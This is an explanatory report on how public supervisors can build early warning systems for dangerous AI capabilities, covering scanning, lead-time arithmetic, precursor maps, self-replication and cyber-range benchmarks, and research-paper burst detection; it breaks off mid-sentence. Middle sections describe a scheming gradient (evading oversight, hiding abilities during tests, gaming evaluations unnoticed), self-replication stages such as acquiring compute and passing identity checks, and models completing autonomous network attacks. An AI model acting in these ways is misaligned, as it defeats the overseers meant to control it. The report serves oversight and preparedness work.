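# Early warning of new AI capabilities: how supervisors can scan for them, combine the evidence and prepare to act

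## What an early warning system for AI capabilities has to do

An early warning system for AI capabilities warns a public authority that AI systems will soon be able to do something dangerous or disruptive, early enough for the authority to prepare. A capability is anything an AI system can do, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software or talking a novice through producing a pathogen, even if nobody yet uses it for that. Such warning systems are modelled on those for natural disasters. *Early warning system*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines one as the whole arrangement of monitoring, forecasting, communication and preparedness that lets people act before a hazardous event, so a forecast that nobody can act on is only part of a system.

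### Frontier AI and its supervisors

Most of the capabilities that worry governments appear first in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes two stages in making the large language models that dominate the field. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across millions or billions of documents. The developer then fine-tunes it on smaller, curated datasets to steer it towards particular tasks and ways of behaving. Most core abilities arise in pre-training, as by-products of learning to predict text.

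That origin makes them hard to foresee. Researchers can estimate in advance how much better a model will get at next-word prediction if the developer adds data and computing power. They cannot reliably say which specific new abilities will come with the improvement, and the UK government noted that users had often discovered surprising ones after release. Researchers dispute whether abilities really jump when models reach a certain size or only seem to, but either way, an ability that nobody predicted is a problem for an authority that has to prepare. Abilities can also grow after training ends. Better prompts, access to tools such as web browsers, and "scaffolds" (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps) can all add to what a model does. People who had no part in building the model can make these additions at a small fraction of the original cost.

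Laws and safeguards need evidence, but the evidence lags behind the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma" because a government may entrench ineffective measures if it acts too early, or leave society exposed if it waits for conclusive data.

The public authorities that face this dilemma, here called supervisors, differ widely in what they can do. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government but has no direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its American counterpart, a division of the Commerce Department, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's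 budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Transformer put the gap at almost six times). The main American commitments are voluntary. Under a one-page accord described in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, leading companies promised internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews. The European Commission has a firmer legal footing, since its enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's commentary *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Financial supervisors are included too, because the banks and insurers they oversee use these models, and criminals may use the models to attack those firms.

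### Scanning, monitoring, forecasting and evaluation

Four activities feed a warning, and people often use their names interchangeably. It helps to separate them by the question each one answers.

Horizon scanning is a systematic search of many sources for early and often ambiguous evidence of change, which practitioners call weak signals. Its purpose is to find coming developments that nobody in the organization has thought of. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) describes one example, a participatory exercise to find weak signals in how AI and data governance affect each other. The exercise was designed to widen the range of futures under consideration, not to estimate their probabilities.

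Monitoring means tracking changes in something we already care about. The AI Security Institute does this when it follows successive models through the same domains. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. The institute found early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, though only in controlled experiments. It concluded that tracking such signs now is essential, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

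Forecasting estimates how likely a future event is or when it will happen. Scaling laws are a narrow but successful example, because researchers can use them to calculate a model's expected error at next-word prediction before training it. Evaluation tests what a model can do today. In 2025, several developers tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies released the models with additional safeguards.

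A warning system needs all four because each has different weaknesses. An authority that relies on evaluation alone learns of a capability only after a model has it, and only if somebody thought to test for it. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often. Scanning alone gives earlier hints but no way to tell which of them matter.

### The test of a useful warning

Whether a warning is worth anything depends on two lengths of time. Lead time runs from the warning to the moment when the capability can do harm. Response time is what the authority, and the firms and services it oversees, need in order to prepare. A warning is useful only if

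lead time > response time.

If hospitals need nine months to secure their networks, even an accurate warning six months before a new kind of automated attack comes three months too late. The authority might still limit the harm by protecting the most exposed hospitals first, but that is a different response, chosen to fit the six months available.

Some responses work only if an authority acts before the first harm occurs. Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Once a developer publishes the trained parameters, which makes the model "open-weight", anyone can copy it and an authority can no longer recall it. An authority that plans to keep a dangerous model from spreading therefore has to act before its release.

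An authority can pass the test by warning earlier or by responding faster. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) emphasizes faster responses. Most present arrangements follow a "predict-then-act" pattern, in which officials rank threats by likelihood and prepare for those at the top of the list. Yet experts' estimates of AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude. The paper argues that states should decide well before any threshold is reached who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise, because they can define those needs across many possible futures without knowing which one will occur. This is a strong argument against spending everything on prediction, but states still need warnings because a prepared team has to know when to start and what it is facing.

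Once an authority has defined an alert (a formal warning that obliges a named recipient to decide something) and the event, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | The capability appears | The capability does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert raised beforehand** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alert raised beforehand** | Miss | Correct silence |

An alert that leaves too little time to respond should count as a miss. The event that an alert predicts has to be the arrival of the capability within a stated period, not any harm that follows. Otherwise, an alert that led to good preparation, and so to no harm, would be recorded as a false alarm.

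Missed warnings and false alarms are not equally harmful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that security policy assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, on the ground that a dangerous capability that catches a government unprepared does far more harm than building testing infrastructure too soon. Bengio and colleagues worry about premature action, but the two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the harm from a false alarm depends largely on the response it triggers. A testing laboratory that opens two years early can still be used, whereas a hasty and ineffective rule can stay in force for a long time. The cheaper and more reversible the response, the more false alarms an authority can tolerate, and the lower it can set the threshold for an alert.

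Barnett argues that several of the developments that could put AI beyond government control may have no visible threshold. Nobody knows how much spread of AI chips is too much, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous further development by itself. He advises acting early, because clearer signals may arrive too late. Where he is right, no indicator will pass the lead-time test, and the authority should take precautions without waiting for an alert.

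### Where the idea comes from

The problem is older than AI. Military intelligence services built warning staffs to detect preparations for a surprise attack, and Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of why this is difficult. She argued that American officials had many signs of the Japanese attack in 1941 but could not pick them out from so much irrelevant or misleading information, so collecting more would not by itself have helped them.

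Early warning research takes its method of scoring alarms from economics. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998), Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart counted an alarm whenever an indicator crossed a set threshold, then checked whether a crisis followed within 24 months. They classed alarms followed by a crisis as good signals and the rest as noise, much as in the table above. They had dozens of past crises to study, but a supervisor of frontier AI has few comparable events, so error rates for AI alerts will be based on little data for some time.

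Health services contributed the practice of searching routinely. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval* (2025) describes how organisations such as the NIHR Innovation Observatory in Britain follow set stages to find promising medical technologies and report on them to decision-makers. Speed matters there too, since finding a technology late may put patients at risk and raise costs. The main difficulty is that early signs tend to appear in news articles and other informal documents, and there are far too many of these to read.

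### The proposal that governments measure AI themselves

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early and full case for applying all this to AI in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, an AI developer. They argued that governments need not have been surprised by developments such as the spread of deepfakes (manipulated video) and commercial facial recognition, since both technologies had been in research for well over a decade. Governments track inflation and road traffic continuously, but for AI they convened experts only now and then. This was too slow, and without continuous data they could not easily tell when an expert group was worth convening.

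Their remedy has two parts, and the first concerns systems already in use. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial face-analysis systems and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST examined more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large demographic disparities. Both were occasional audits, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, so that officials would see when a product failed a known standard and companies would have a reason to fix it.

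The other half concerns capabilities still in development, and it bears more directly on early warning. Governments would count publications to see which research fields were attracting attention, and follow scores on benchmarks (standard tests that researchers share) to see where progress was real. They could compare scores on an image-recognition test with scores on deliberately harder variants of it, to learn whether reliability was keeping up with raw ability. They would also watch the inputs to AI, which are computing power, data, money and talent, because these can change before results do. For language models, the computing power used in training is closely related to what the model can later do, so knowing who is using a lot of it gives early notice of who may soon field a highly capable system. Similarly, a burst of work on AI for cyberattack might prompt more spending on cyber defence.

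They wanted governments to own the core of this work and contract outside specialists for parts of it. In-house teams would fit their measurements to actual decisions, and the state would build up staff who understand the technology. They predicted that if governments held back, private interests would fill the gap with measurements that suited themselves. They thought the scheme was most likely to fail if the measurement body had no connection to the people making decisions, so they proposed small pilot projects, each tied to a specific policy need.

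Much of the 2021 design still holds. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, found that decision-makers still often lack the information to see when they should intervene, and they list predicting future developments among the unsolved problems. One part of the design now looks too modest. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to examine what any customer could buy, without privileged access to company information. If a capability first appears inside a developer's laboratory, the supervisor would then learn of it only on the day of release. Barnett warns that a catastrophically dangerous model could be trained and released without officials knowing it existed, and he asks for mandatory reporting by developers.

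### The pace the system has to match

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives an idea of how fast AI capabilities are improving. It is produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation outside government, and combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. In a data insight, Epoch AI (September 2026) put the rise of the best score at 14 points a year since September 2024. For scale, Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. Supervisors can use the index to notice that general progress has sped up or slowed down, but not to find out whether the next model will be able to hack into a bank.

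The other measure is the length of task that AI can handle, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, records the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, against about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time. About four months is a reasonable working figure for the doubling time, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks.

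A doubling time turns the lead-time test into arithmetic. Suppose that a certain harm becomes possible once models can complete tasks of length H, that the supervisor needs a time R to prepare, and that task length doubles every D. The alert then has to go out while the best models are still at

H × 2^(−R/D).

If the response time is one year and the doubling time is four months, the supervisor has to raise the alert when models reach an eighth of the dangerous length. With a doubling time of 89 days, the threshold is about a seventeenth, and at the slower rate since 2019 it is a little over a quarter. At an eighth, models will still look far from dangerous, and the official who raises the alert will have to defend it by pointing to a trend. If the supervisor can cut its response time to four months, it can wait until models reach half the dangerous length. This calculation is simplified,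 since real harm also depends on obstacles outside the model, but it shows why a faster response is worth as much as an earlier signal.

### The chain of tasks

A warning system has seven tasks: choose, scan, combine, alert, rehearse, act and review. The supervisor chooses which capabilities to watch and sets in advance the measurable indicators that would show each one approaching. It scans research, investment, computing capacity and developers' own disclosures for signals relevant to those indicators. It combines the signals into one estimate, checking each conclusion against sources that could not all be wrong for the same reason. When the estimate crosses a threshold agreed beforehand, it alerts a named person who must then make a decision. Transformer describes a case without that obligation. The American centre appears to have tested a model days before the government took the model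 offline, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, and nobody in the federal government is legally required to listen to it.

Rehearsal should come before an alert, because it is meant to shorten the response by settling roles and finding gaps while nothing is at stake. After an alert, the recipient acts, and the supervisor then reviews its hits, misses and false alarms and adjusts the indicators and thresholds. UNDRR asks for the same kind of feedback in natural hazard warnings, and cautions that the failure of one component can cause the whole system to fail.

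## Choosing the capabilities to watch and the indicators for each

A supervisor cannot test for everything an AI system might do, so it needs a short list of capabilities to watch and a reason for each. One way to build the list is to work backwards from a harm. The supervisor asks what an AI system would have to be able to do to cause the harm, and then which simpler abilities, called precursor capabilities, the system would need first. The supervisor then picks a measurable indicator for each precursor.

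### Working backwards from a harm

Nuclear engineers have reasoned in this way for half a century. In fault tree analysis, they name an undesired event, such as damage to a reactor core, and work out which equipment failures and human errors could combine to cause it. They join causes with AND where all must occur together, and with OR where any one is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

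The same logic helps a supervisor decide what to measure. Suppose an AI system can shut down a hospital only if it can get into the network AND spread from machine to machine AND avoid detection. The harm becomes possible only when the last of these abilities emerges, so the supervisor should watch that one most closely. If there are two ways into the network, joined by OR, the supervisor has to watch both, because a model that is poor at one may be good at the other.

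Engineers who use fault trees assume that they can list in advance the ways a system may fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that this assumption holds much better for reactors and aircraft than for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings. A supervisor can therefore work backwards from any harm it has thought of, but the method won't supply a complete list of harms.

### Asking experts which advances unlock others

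A capability that does not exist yet has no failure records from which to build a tree. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose consulting experts instead. They call their warning signs "canaries", after the birds miners used to detect bad air, and their method has three steps.

The organisers first collect milestones from a deliberately mixed group of experts. They ask where today's methods break down and treat overcoming each limitation as a milestone. Machine learning researchers know a lot about these limitations, but would mostly be guessing if asked to name the milestones on the way to human-level AI. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest starting with interviews, then surveying a much larger group to see which milestones are widely accepted.

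Next, the experts draw a causal graph. Each milestone is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The group can give arrows a stricter meaning, such as that A is necessary for B. Members can each draw a graph and merge their graphs after a moderated discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree. Researchers already make assumptions about which advances will lead to others when they choose what to work on, and drawing the graph makes those assumptions explicit.

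Finally, the experts choose which milestones to use as canaries. A milestone qualifies if many arrows lead out of it, or if an important later milestone can't be reached without it.

One of Cremer and Whittlestone's two examples of the method concerns the use of algorithms to manipulate voters. They would ask people who run online influence campaigns what holds them back. A likely answer is that automated accounts are poor at conversation, so their targets notice and leave. Language technology researchers and experts on how language develops in children and animals would then map the advances that would make the accounts more convincing. A possible canary is sentiment analysis, the ability to detect attitudes and emotions in text. The example is hypothetical, since they assumed that poor conversation was the bottleneck and held no workshop.

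The other example has some real data behind it. It concerns high-level machine intelligence, which they define as performance at the level of an average adult on the cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts, from computer science to neuroscience, about what kept machine learning from reaching that level. She and Whittlestone turned the answers into milestones and drew the arrows themselves, so they call the map "far from definitive". It yielded three candidate canaries:

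- forming abstract representations whose parts a system can separate and reuse
- flexible memory, meaning the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it and revise it
- reasoning about things that are not visible in a scene, such as quantities or intentions.

Flexible memory has many outgoing arrows because other abilities seem to need it. A system that learns continuously must be able to revise what it stored earlier, and a system that plans for a distant reward must remember which actions led to past rewards.

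These canaries are not yet indicators, because the method does not specify a test for each one. A supervisor that adopts it has to decide, for example, which test will measure "flexible memory".

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge other difficulties. Poorly understood milestones often break up into several smaller ones. New research may also add arrows that turn an ordinary milestone into a canary, so the map needs regular revision. Maps are less reliable for broader events. A wrong map could draw attention to the wrong field, and even a good one could speed up the research it was meant to monitor by showing researchers what to work on. They reply that the realistic alternative is each scholar's private guess, which they expect to be wrong more often. They would also set a low bar for naming a canary, since watching one too many does less harm than missing one. They accept that only a trial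 can show how accurate the maps are.

The most serious difficulty for a supervisor is timing. The method assumes a gap between the canary and the event it warns of, but Cremer and Whittlestone concede that some canaries may set off very rapid progress. Such a canary may fail the lead-time test even if the map is accurate.

### Zones on the way to a red line

Pistillo and Stix, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, link milestones more strictly in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024). They define a precursory capability as a "but for" skill, one without which the later capability is impossible. In their analogy, a burglar who wants to empty a vault must be able to pick locks, which takes knowledge of lock mechanisms and good hand-eye coordination. More basically, the burglar must be able to see or feel the vault. They sort such skills into zones along a gradient that ends at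 a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

The worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with those it was meant to have. In the mildest zone, a model can reason about itself and about others' ability to affect it. Next, it can reason about the oversight it is under, and then about the need to evade or disable that oversight. Later, it can lie about its goals or hide its abilities during tests, first under ordinary oversight and then under strong oversight. At the red line, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing. The order is meant to be causal, because a model cannot reason about undermining oversight until it can reason that others can affect it.

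If a capability could not arise but for some precursor, the absence of that precursor rules the capability out, while its presence shows only that one obstacle has gone. Basic skills therefore give early warning but many false alarms. For example, many people with good hand-eye coordination never rob a bank. Specialised skills such as lock-picking give later but more reliable warning, so a supervisor needs some indicators of each kind.

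The assumed links between precursors and a capability can also be wrong. A burglar who talks the manager into revealing the safe's combination does not need to pick locks, and an AI system may likewise reach a capability by a route no human would take. Before treating a missing precursor as evidence that a capability is absent, the supervisor should look for ways a system could reach the capability without it.

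Pistillo and Stix designed the zones to make developers disclose sooner. They surveyed the rules and voluntary commitments of 2024 and found that developers usually shared information about capabilities late, often only at release. Under the scheme, a developer would report each precursor when its own tests first detect it, before deployment. AI safety institutes would receive the reports, protect them more strictly the closer the precursor is to the red line, and warn their counterparts abroad. The scheme depends on developers agreeing on a common map and testing for every skill on it. Legal reporting thresholds may not follow the same map, so a supervisor may have to ask for some of the test results separately.

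### RepliBench and the parts of self-replication

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) already measures one dangerous capability, self-replication, by testing the stages it involves. A self-replicating model makes working copies of itself on other computers, which could put it beyond its developer's control. AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, covers four stages: getting the model's trained parameters, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy on it, and keeping access to that computing power. Its 20 evaluations include tests of whether a model can pass the identity checks that financial services require and whether it can buy computing time from a cloud provider.

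On 11 of these evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to set up a copy and keep it running. For most of that period, models would probably have failed a test of the whole process, and their progress would have been missed.

Scores for separate stages of a task can also mislead, because a model is much less likely to complete all the stages than any one of them. If a model succeeds at each of four stages 60% of the time, and the stages are independent, it completes all four in 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of attempts. At 90% per stage, the figure is 66%. In practice the stages are not independent, and a model can often retry a failed step, but the arithmetic shows how steady improvement at each stage can look like a sudden jump in success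 at the full task.

AISI's RepliBench uses simplified versions of the real tasks involved in self-replication. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that even a perfect score would not establish that a model could replicate itself in the world, or that it would try. RepliBench also does not test the stages together in one run. To address this gap, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) combines hacking and copying in a single experiment. A supervisor should supplement scores for each stage with an occasional test of the whole process.

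### An indicator sheet for autonomous network attack

An indicator sheet puts all this on one page for one harm. For example, the harm might be that attackers with little skill use AI agents to break into many organisations at once, steal their data and halt their services. The capability behind it is taking full control of a real, defended network, starting with no login and working without human help.

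Tests of single hacking skills no longer give much warning. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The sheet therefore relies on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a complete attack.

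AISI's cyber range The Last Ones is a weakly defended corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a 32-step attack chain grouped into nine milestones, including reconnaissance, credential theft and movement between machines. Human experts would need about 20 hours to complete the chain, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three.

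Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the range's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The test was easier than a real attack in several respects. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

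Two of the precursors below come from these ranges, and the third is based on the missing security team. The readings are real, but the triggers, lead times and owners are illustrative.

| | Long attack chain | Unplanned route | Active defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model must do | Carry out a many-step attack on a weakly defended network | Find its own way through a hardened network | Do the same while a security team tries to stop it |
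| Source | The Last Ones (AISI) | Zero Energy (AISI) | A range with human defenders, plus incident reports |
| Latest reading | Complete in 6 of 10 attempts, May 2026 | Complete in every finished run by two models, December 2026 | None from Zero Energy |
| Reading that triggers attention (illustrative) | Average run reaches milestone 5 of 9 | 1 complete attack in 10 attempts | 1 complete attack in 10 attempts |
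| Expected lead time (illustrative) | 16 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Owner (illustrative) | Head of cyber testing | Head of cyber testing | Liaison officer at the national cyber agency |

A trigger for attention, which is weaker than an alert, requires the owner to examine the evidence within a few days. The rules for alert levels determine what happens next.

The sheet adds up three intervals to get the lead times. The first is the period of about eight months between AISI's April test of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and the Zero Energy results at the start of December. The sheet then assumes another four months until a model can beat active defenders, and four more until an open-weight model, which anyone can run without safeguards, can do the same. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months between the best models and open-weight ones on cyber tasks in 2025, and has since found a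 narrower gap.

If hospitals need nine months to secure their networks, only the 16-month warning comes early enough. Waiting until a model solves a range like Zero Energy would leave too little time for a full response, even though no model has yet beaten a live security team in these tests. The supervisor should therefore base its main trigger on the long attack chain and accept more false alarms.

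Even 16 months may be optimistic. The AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a determined attacker may not need to wait for an open-weight model. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted that many organisations also have weaker defences than Zero Energy's simulated network. He warned, however, that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

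The sheet should specify which number the owner records. For GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy, Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours, while The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours. The figures may describe different runs, but an owner who recorded the first figure this year and the second next year would show a change where there was none.

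Measurements from outside government are a useful check on official estimates. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with ten security professionals and found that the length of offensive cyber tasks the models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This broadly agrees with AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, though Lyptus used METR's method and its result would be affected by any flaws in it.

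### What a fixed list misses

The main objection to this approach is that a list contains only what somebody thought of. Cremer and Whittlestone admit that their method offers no help in choosing the event it starts from. Zero Energy shows that testers can be surprised even within a field they watch closely. AISI spent five months building the range, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. The Jakarta Post reports that the models did original security research to solve it, which AISI had not seen a model do before. A sheet that recorded only whether the attack succeeded would have left out that research, which was the most important observation.

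A list can also miss small steps that add up. The AI Security Institute improved the instructions and tools around an existing model, which raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. In a related comparison, the institute's best setup reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the token budget (the amount of text a model may process) that an unoptimised setup needed. These gains did not involve a new model release, so a supervisor that tests only at release would have missed them.

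Supervisors can reduce the risk of surprise by searching beyond the list. The unit should spend part of its time scanning with no indicator in mind, and its analysts should read the records of test runs to see how a model succeeded. Jackson and colleagues describe a more systematic aid, a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that takes assessors through categories of AI capabilities, knowledge, access and areas of impact, so that they do not start only from familiar scenarios. Scenario exercises can add signposts that nobody had considered. These methods make someone responsible for looking for unimagined dangers, but do not ensure that anyone will notice them.

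Continuous tracking catches gains that come in small steps. If an analyst investigates only when a score rises by ten points between readings, four successive rises of eight points would add up to 32 without triggering an investigation. The owner should therefore also compare each reading with the one from a year earlier, and retest existing models when better tools for them appear. Scores for partial progress help too. On Zero Energy, the published result went from no successes to success in every completed run within a few models. Pass-or-fail scoring gave no warning of this, but a count of milestones might have.

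Supervisors also need to revise the list on a fixed schedule, and once a year is not often enough. AISI estimated the doubling time for cyber tasks at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and two models then substantially exceeded the faster trend. A review every three months would have been about right for that period, with an extra one whenever models reach the ceiling of a test or do something unexpected.

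Work on a replacement test has to begin well before models reach the current test's ceiling. If a new range takes five months to build and the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, that length will grow about 2.4-fold (2^(5/4)) during construction. A range whose tasks are only twice as long as today's models can handle will therefore be out of date when it opens.

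## Scanning research papers and patents

Supervisors can search published research for capabilities that nobody is tracking yet, since a new method may appear in a paper well before anyone builds a product with it. Researchers publish far more than any team can read, so a supervisor needs a scanner, which is software that selects a few topics for experts to review. Scanners are fairly good at identifying topics that are already growing, but much worse at spotting those about to emerge. They also cannot detect work that developers don't publish.

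### From millions of documents to a short list

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs a scanner that covers all of science. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version, which drew on 382.8 million records from four databases, one of them Chinese. Many papers appear in more than one database, so the software compared details such as title, year, abstract and authors' surnames, and treated two records as the same document if at least three details matched. A looser comparison of titles and abstracts caught more copies, leaving 237.6 million documents. If the duplicates had stayed in, a topic might have seemed to double just because a second database had begun to cover it.

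The software then has to group the documents by topic. It can search for keywords, but CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* warns that keyword lists take a long time to build and can become outdated. They are also little use for finding a topic that has no name yet. Rahkovsky and colleagues instead grouped papers that cite each other much more than they cite other papers. They used 1.4 billion citation links and found 126,915 clusters of at least 50 papers, 600 of which were about AI.

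CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory now groups papers by meaning as well as by citations. Its *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that citations alone sometimes put articles on very different subjects into one cluster. A language model now converts each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can link two papers even if neither cites the other.

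The last two steps are to measure how fast each cluster's share of all publications is growing and to send the fastest-growing clusters to experts. The measure has to be share because the databases themselves get bigger every year. Reviewing the clusters soon uses up the experts' time. Rahkovsky and colleagues forecast unusually fast growth for 161 of the 600 AI clusters, and an expert who spent half a day on each would need about 80 working days.

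Grouping also leaves out some documents. Software that groups papers by citation cannot place a paper that has no citation links, and those links are often missing for papers in languages other than English. Only 11.4 million of the 33.5 million documents with Chinese titles ended up in a cluster, compared with 92 million of the 159.9 million with English titles. Some of the omitted documents were probably not research articles. Even so, if the map shows little Chinese-language research, a supervisor should not conclude that little is being done.

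New fields have a similar problem. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the software builds its clusters from papers more than 1,000 days old, then adds each newer paper to the cluster it fits best. The Observatory last rebuilt the nearly 92,000 clusters in summer 2025, so a field that has begun since then will show up as growth in an older cluster, probably under that cluster's name.

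### Detecting a burst

A simpler technique works on words and needs no clusters. Computer scientist Jon Kleinberg introduced it in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (2002) to find periods when a term suddenly becomes more common. Monthly counts vary by chance, so the technique has to distinguish a real rise from a chance increase in a single month.

Kleinberg's basic model assumes that a term is always in one of two states, normal or bursting, each with its own rate of use. For every month, the software calculates how much better the bursting rate explains the count than the normal rate does. It subtracts a fixed penalty each time the term enters the bursting state, but nothing when it returns to normal. It then picks the sequence of states with the highest total. The penalty prevents a single slightly high month from counting as a burst.

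Suppose a scanner reads 1,000 papers a month, a phrase normally appears in 10 of them, and we define a burst as twice that rate. A month in which r papers use the phrase scores

r × ln 2 + (1,000 − r) × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.703r − 10.15.

The penalty for entering a burst is the natural logarithm of the number of months, so for a year it is ln 12, or about 2.5.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
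|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using the phrase | 7 | 8 | 6 | 16 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 6 |
| Score | −5.2 | −4.5 | −5.9 | 1.1 | −5.2 | −5.9 | −4.5 | −5.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | −5.9 |

Month 4 scores 1.1, below the threshold of 2.5, so the software ignores it. Months 9 to 11 together score 4.0 and count as a burst, even though month 9 on its own looks exactly like month 4. The running total passes 2.5 in month 10, the second month of the rise. A simple alarm set at 16 papers would have given a false alarm in month 4, and one set at 18 would have missed the burst.

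A supervisor can run this every week on new preprints (papers posted online before peer review), so it is much faster than waiting for clusters to form. But it measures only attention. A phrase can burst because a conference chose it as a theme, so somebody still has to read the papers.

### What makes a technology "emerging"

Scanners often count growth without anyone having defined what they are looking for. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, took the definitions in 12 earlier studies and distilled them into five attributes:

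- radical novelty: the technology works on a different principle from its rivals, or serves a purpose new to its field
- relatively fast growth, compared with other technologies in the same field
- coherence: a community of researchers forms around it, and it keeps an identity separate from the fields it came from
- prominent impact: it could greatly change one field or the whole economy
- uncertainty and ambiguity: its main effects are still to come, and people disagree about what it is for.

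The attributes appear at different times. At the start, a technology is highly novel, but its growth is slow or has not begun, and its boundaries are hard to draw. Growth and coherence come later, as novelty fades. A scanner that ranks topics by growth will therefore miss the early stage, when a warning would be most useful.

Rotolo and colleagues also point out that a radically new technology need not depend on new science. Engineers made smartphones mostly by combining existing technologies. Better tools around an existing AI model can likewise add a capability without creating a new research field for a scanner to find.

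### The FUSE programme

In September 2011, IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, launched Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) to try to automate the search, according to ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Program to Enable the Rapid Discovery of Emerging Technical* (2011). Its hypothesis was that emerging technologies leave visible traces in public papers and patents. IARPA wanted software that would flag promising technical terms in English and Chinese and give analysts the evidence for each one. GovLoop's *Intel community operative builds electronic crystal ball* reports that BAE Systems, Raytheon, SRI International and Columbia University won contracts.

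FUSE ran until 2017, and its managers struggled most with how to define success. Dewey Murdick, its founding manager, later gave an account of this with two co-authors. As Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) explain in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, the managers consulted potential users and settled on two minimum figures. At least 33% of the terms the software picked had to become prominent (its precision), and the picks had to include at least 50% of all the terms that did (its recall). That allows two false alarms and one miss for every hit. Weather forecasters combine the three counts in a critical success index, which here is

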